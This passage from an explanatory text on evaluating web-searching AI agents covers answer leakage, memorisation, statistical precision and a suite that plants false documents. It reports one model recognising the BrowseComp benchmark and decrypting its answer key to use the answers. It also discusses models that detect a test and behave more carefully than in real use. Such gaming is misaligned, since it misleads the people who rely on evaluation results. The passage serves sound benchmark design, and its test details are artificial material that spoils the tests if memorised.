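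Dammu searched for the exact wording of questions from five widely used sets in *Information-Seeking Agents in the Wild* (2026), a University of Washington dissertation. The results included a page with both the question and its answer for between 1.5% (WebQuestions) and 9.2% (SQuAD) of the questions in each set. On average, these pages ranked between about third and tenth, high enough for an agent to read them. Some were legitimate sources, such as the Wikipedia paragraphs that SQuAD's questions are about, which an agent is supposed to find. But most of the SQuAD matches came from the dataset's own website, which leaks the answers.

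### Models that recognise the test

A model may also work out that it is taking a test and deliberately look for the answers. The OECD incident record *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) describes Claude identifying the BrowseComp benchmark, decrypting its answer key and using the answers. Han and colleagues had warned the year before that agents might learn to get past simple encryption.

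The leaked answers had a small effect on the score. Anthropic later corrected the model's system card, the report that accompanies its release, after a better check flagged more "unintended solutions". Marking three more answers wrong lowered the single-agent score from 83.97% to 83.73%. In a set-up with several agents, the check flagged 11 answers. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, eight of the 11 answers were still correct.

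A model that recognizes it is being tested could distort the results more when the test uses misleading documents. It might infer that it is being tested from a question that strings together obscure clues, or from a company that seems to exist only in the test documents. It might then check its sources more carefully than it would for an ordinary user, and so adopt fewer false answers than it would in real use. Designers can make this less likely by writing questions that resemble real requests. They can also search the logs for remarks about being tested and publish results with and without those runs, though a model may detect a test without mentioning it.

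### Remedies for leaks and memory

Blocking sites known to host leaked answers is the simplest defence. The November 2026 evaluation of *Bathys* blocked all Hugging Face pages, rejected searches and pages that contained benchmark names, and filtered out results that reproduced much of the question. These filters can miss a reworded copy. Dammu points out that leaks also appear on sites such as Wikipedia and arXiv, a repository of research papers, so blocking every site with a leak would remove good evidence. Dataset authors insert markers to keep test questions out of training data, but these offer little protection, because Han and colleagues found copies from which other people had removed them.

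A fixed collection is a stronger defence, provided that the agent has no other access to the web. It also gives every agent the same documents, so later runs can repeat the test exactly. Chen and colleagues built BrowseComp-Plus from BrowseComp's 1,266 questions as follows:

1. They gave o3 each question with its answer and asked for web pages that supported every clue. This failed for 124 questions.
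2. They dropped another 137 questions because they could not download all of the pages.
3. Fourteen students spent more than 400 hours marking the passages that supported each clue, and looked for replacements where a page fell short. They could confirm 830 questions.
4. To add distracting documents, GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler searches, and the researchers collected up to 100 Google results for each.

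The final collection averages about six evidence documents and 76 distracting ones per question. The agent may still be unable to see some of the evidence, because the standard search tool returns only the first 512 tokens of a document. For 13.5% of the questions, that part of the labelled documents did not contain the answer.

Models can still answer from memory when the document collection is fixed. *LiveBrowseComp* reports that six models answered an average of 26.1% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly in at least one of four closed-book attempts. This fell to 6.2% when the models could search the collection after the researchers had removed all the evidence. Irrelevant results seem to draw models away from answers they can give without searching. Subtracting a closed-book score from a search score is therefore a poor correction for memory, and removing the questions that a model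 can answer without documents is better.

Invented worlds, such as the one Shah and Ozgur wrote, protect against both leaks and memory until someone publishes the material, but a model may notice that the world is invented. Questions about recent events avoid this problem because the facts are real. *LiveBrowseComp* uses obscure recent events with stable answers, and its reviewers dropped any question that one of three people could solve within 30 minutes. People solved 31% of the final questions and 30% of BrowseComp's, so the two sets seem about equally hard for them. Models ranked differently on the two sets, however. GLM 5.1 led the open models on BrowseComp with 68.0%, ahead of DeepSeek v3.2 with 51.4%, but on *LiveBrowseComp* it scored 33.9%, behind DeepSeek's 37.6%.

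New questions soon become outdated. The 335 questions are also available on Hugging Face, so an agent with open web access could find them there. A private collection of documents about invented or very recent events gives the best protection against leaked answers, and designers should replace the questions after publishing them.

### How precise a difference is

Suppose an agent answers 200 questions once in the clean condition and once with a false document added. It gets 160 right in the clean condition and 120 with the false document.

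| | Right with false document | Wrong with false document |
|---|---|---|
| Right in clean condition | 112 | 48 |
| Wrong in clean condition | 8 | 32 |

The agent lost 48 correct answers and gained eight, so accuracy fell by 40/200, or 20 points. Because this is a paired test, the standard error of the drop depends on the questions whose outcome changed:

√(48 + 8 − (48 − 8)²/200) ÷ 200 = √48 ÷ 200 = 0.0346.

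Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of ±6.8 points, so the drop is probably between 13 and 27 points. An analyst who ignored the pairing and treated the results as two separate groups of 200 would get

√(0.8 × 0.2/200 + 0.6 × 0.4/200) = 0.0447,

or ±8.8 points. Two separate groups would need about 333 questions each to match the precision of the paired test.

Pairing helps because a question that is hard in one condition is usually hard in the other. If the agent had instead lost 70 answers and gained 30, the drop would still be 20 points but the paired interval would be ±9.4. Designers can use a small pilot to estimate *c*, the share of questions whose outcome changes in either direction, and *d*, the drop in accuracy. The number of questions needed for an interval of ±*h* is then about

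1.96² × (*c* − *d*²) ÷ *h*².

In the example, *c* is 0.28 and *d* is 0.2, so an interval of ±5 points would take about 370 questions.

These formulas don't work when an agent never fails, because they give an interval of zero width. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in 200 independent runs is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰. This equals 5% when *p* is about 1.5%, so no failures in 200 questions is still compatible with a failure rate as high as about 1.5%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 questions without a failure, and 0.1% takes about 3,000.

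### Repeated runs of the same question

Agents can give different answers to the same question, so many tests run each question several times. Han and colleagues ran one question set four times to reduce the effect of this variation, and *LiveBrowseComp* averages four runs. But five runs of one question provide less information than one run each of five questions, because a question that misleads an agent once is likely to mislead it again.

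Let *m* be the number of runs per question and *ρ* the correlation between runs of the same question. The effective sample size is

total runs ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

With 200 questions, five runs each and *ρ* = 0.6, the 1,000 runs give about as much information as 294 independent runs. If accuracy is 60%, the interval is ±5.6 points. Running each question once would give ±6.8 points, and unlimited runs of the same 200 questions would give ±5.3. Treating all 1,000 runs as independent would give ±3.0, which is much too narrow.

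The analyst can avoid this error by averaging the runs for each question and calculating the interval from those averages. In a paired test, the figure for each question is its average in one condition minus its average in the other. This matters when models have similar scores. The top four models on *LiveBrowseComp* scored between 40.0% and 43.2%, and its 335 questions are probably too few to determine the order of those models, however many times each one answers them.

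Questions can also be related. Shah and Ozgur's questions all come from four invented worlds, so a mistake in one world's documents could affect many questions. A suite should therefore spread its questions over many unrelated sets of documents, and its designers should check whether the result changes when they leave out one set.

Scoring an agent on whether it succeeds at least once also makes repeated runs hard to interpret. An agent that adopts a false answer in 10% of its runs has a 34% chance of doing so at least once in four runs. Both figures are useful, but they measure different things.

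### A suite with five conditions

The following suite has 200 questions like the drug-trial example, each about a different invented trial. The agent searches a fixed collection and has no other network access. Conditions without a planted document include a harmless document of similar length instead. The agent is prompted to answer from what it finds and to state how well supported the answer is. The prompt doesn't include a warning about any type of document.

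| Condition | Documents about the trial | Desired response | Main check | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | A registry record giving 412 | 412, with the record cited | People can find the record with the same search tool | 600 |
| Missing | Related pages with no enrolment figure | A statement that the agent found no figure | No document in the collection gives or implies the figure | 600 |
| False, with a refutation in reach | The registry record and a news item giving 650 | 412 | The log shows which of the two the agent received before it answered | 1,000 |
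| False, with no refutation | The news item giving 650 | Abstention, or 650 attributed to the news item and described as unconfirmed | Nothing in the collection contradicts 650 | 600 |
| True but about something else | The registry record and the record of another trial, which enrolled 650 | 412 | Two readers agree that the second record does not answer the question | 600 |

Most conditions have three runs per question. The condition with a refutation has five because the analyst has to separate runs where the agent received the registry record from runs where it did not. Comparing the two groups across questions could be misleading, since the record may be easier to find on easy questions. With five runs, many questions should have runs of both kinds, so the analyst can compare them within the same question.

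Two additional sets of 200 runs check the design and bring the total to 3,800. In the first, the agent answers each question without any sources. The trials are invented, so an agent that gives the true figure, 412, has either guessed or seen the material, and the question should be dropped. The second set repeats the condition with no refutation, but the news item gives 412 instead of the false figure, 650. If the agent cannot tell the two versions apart, it should present the figure as established about equally often in both. A clear gap would suggest that something about the false figure showed the agent it was false.

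To keep an agent from succeeding by always trusting registries, half of the questions should put the error in the registry entry and the right total in a news report with patient counts for every hospital. The same reversal applies to the conditions with only one document.

A program can first sort the answers by the figures they contain. A model grader then reads any answer that contains both figures, neither figure or a warning, and assigns it to one of the outcomes that the suite records. People should label 100 randomly chosen answers from each condition. If they find no grading errors in a sample, the error rate in that condition could still be as high as 3%.

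For conditional deference, a question can count as clean-correct if the agent gets it right in at least two of its three clean runs. If 160 questions qualify and the agent switches to the planted answer on half of them, the interval for that rate is about ±8 points. The condition with the second trial's record uses the same wrong figure, 650, so the two rates can be compared directly. The difference is how much more often the agent accepts a false claim about the right trial than a true claim about the wrong one.
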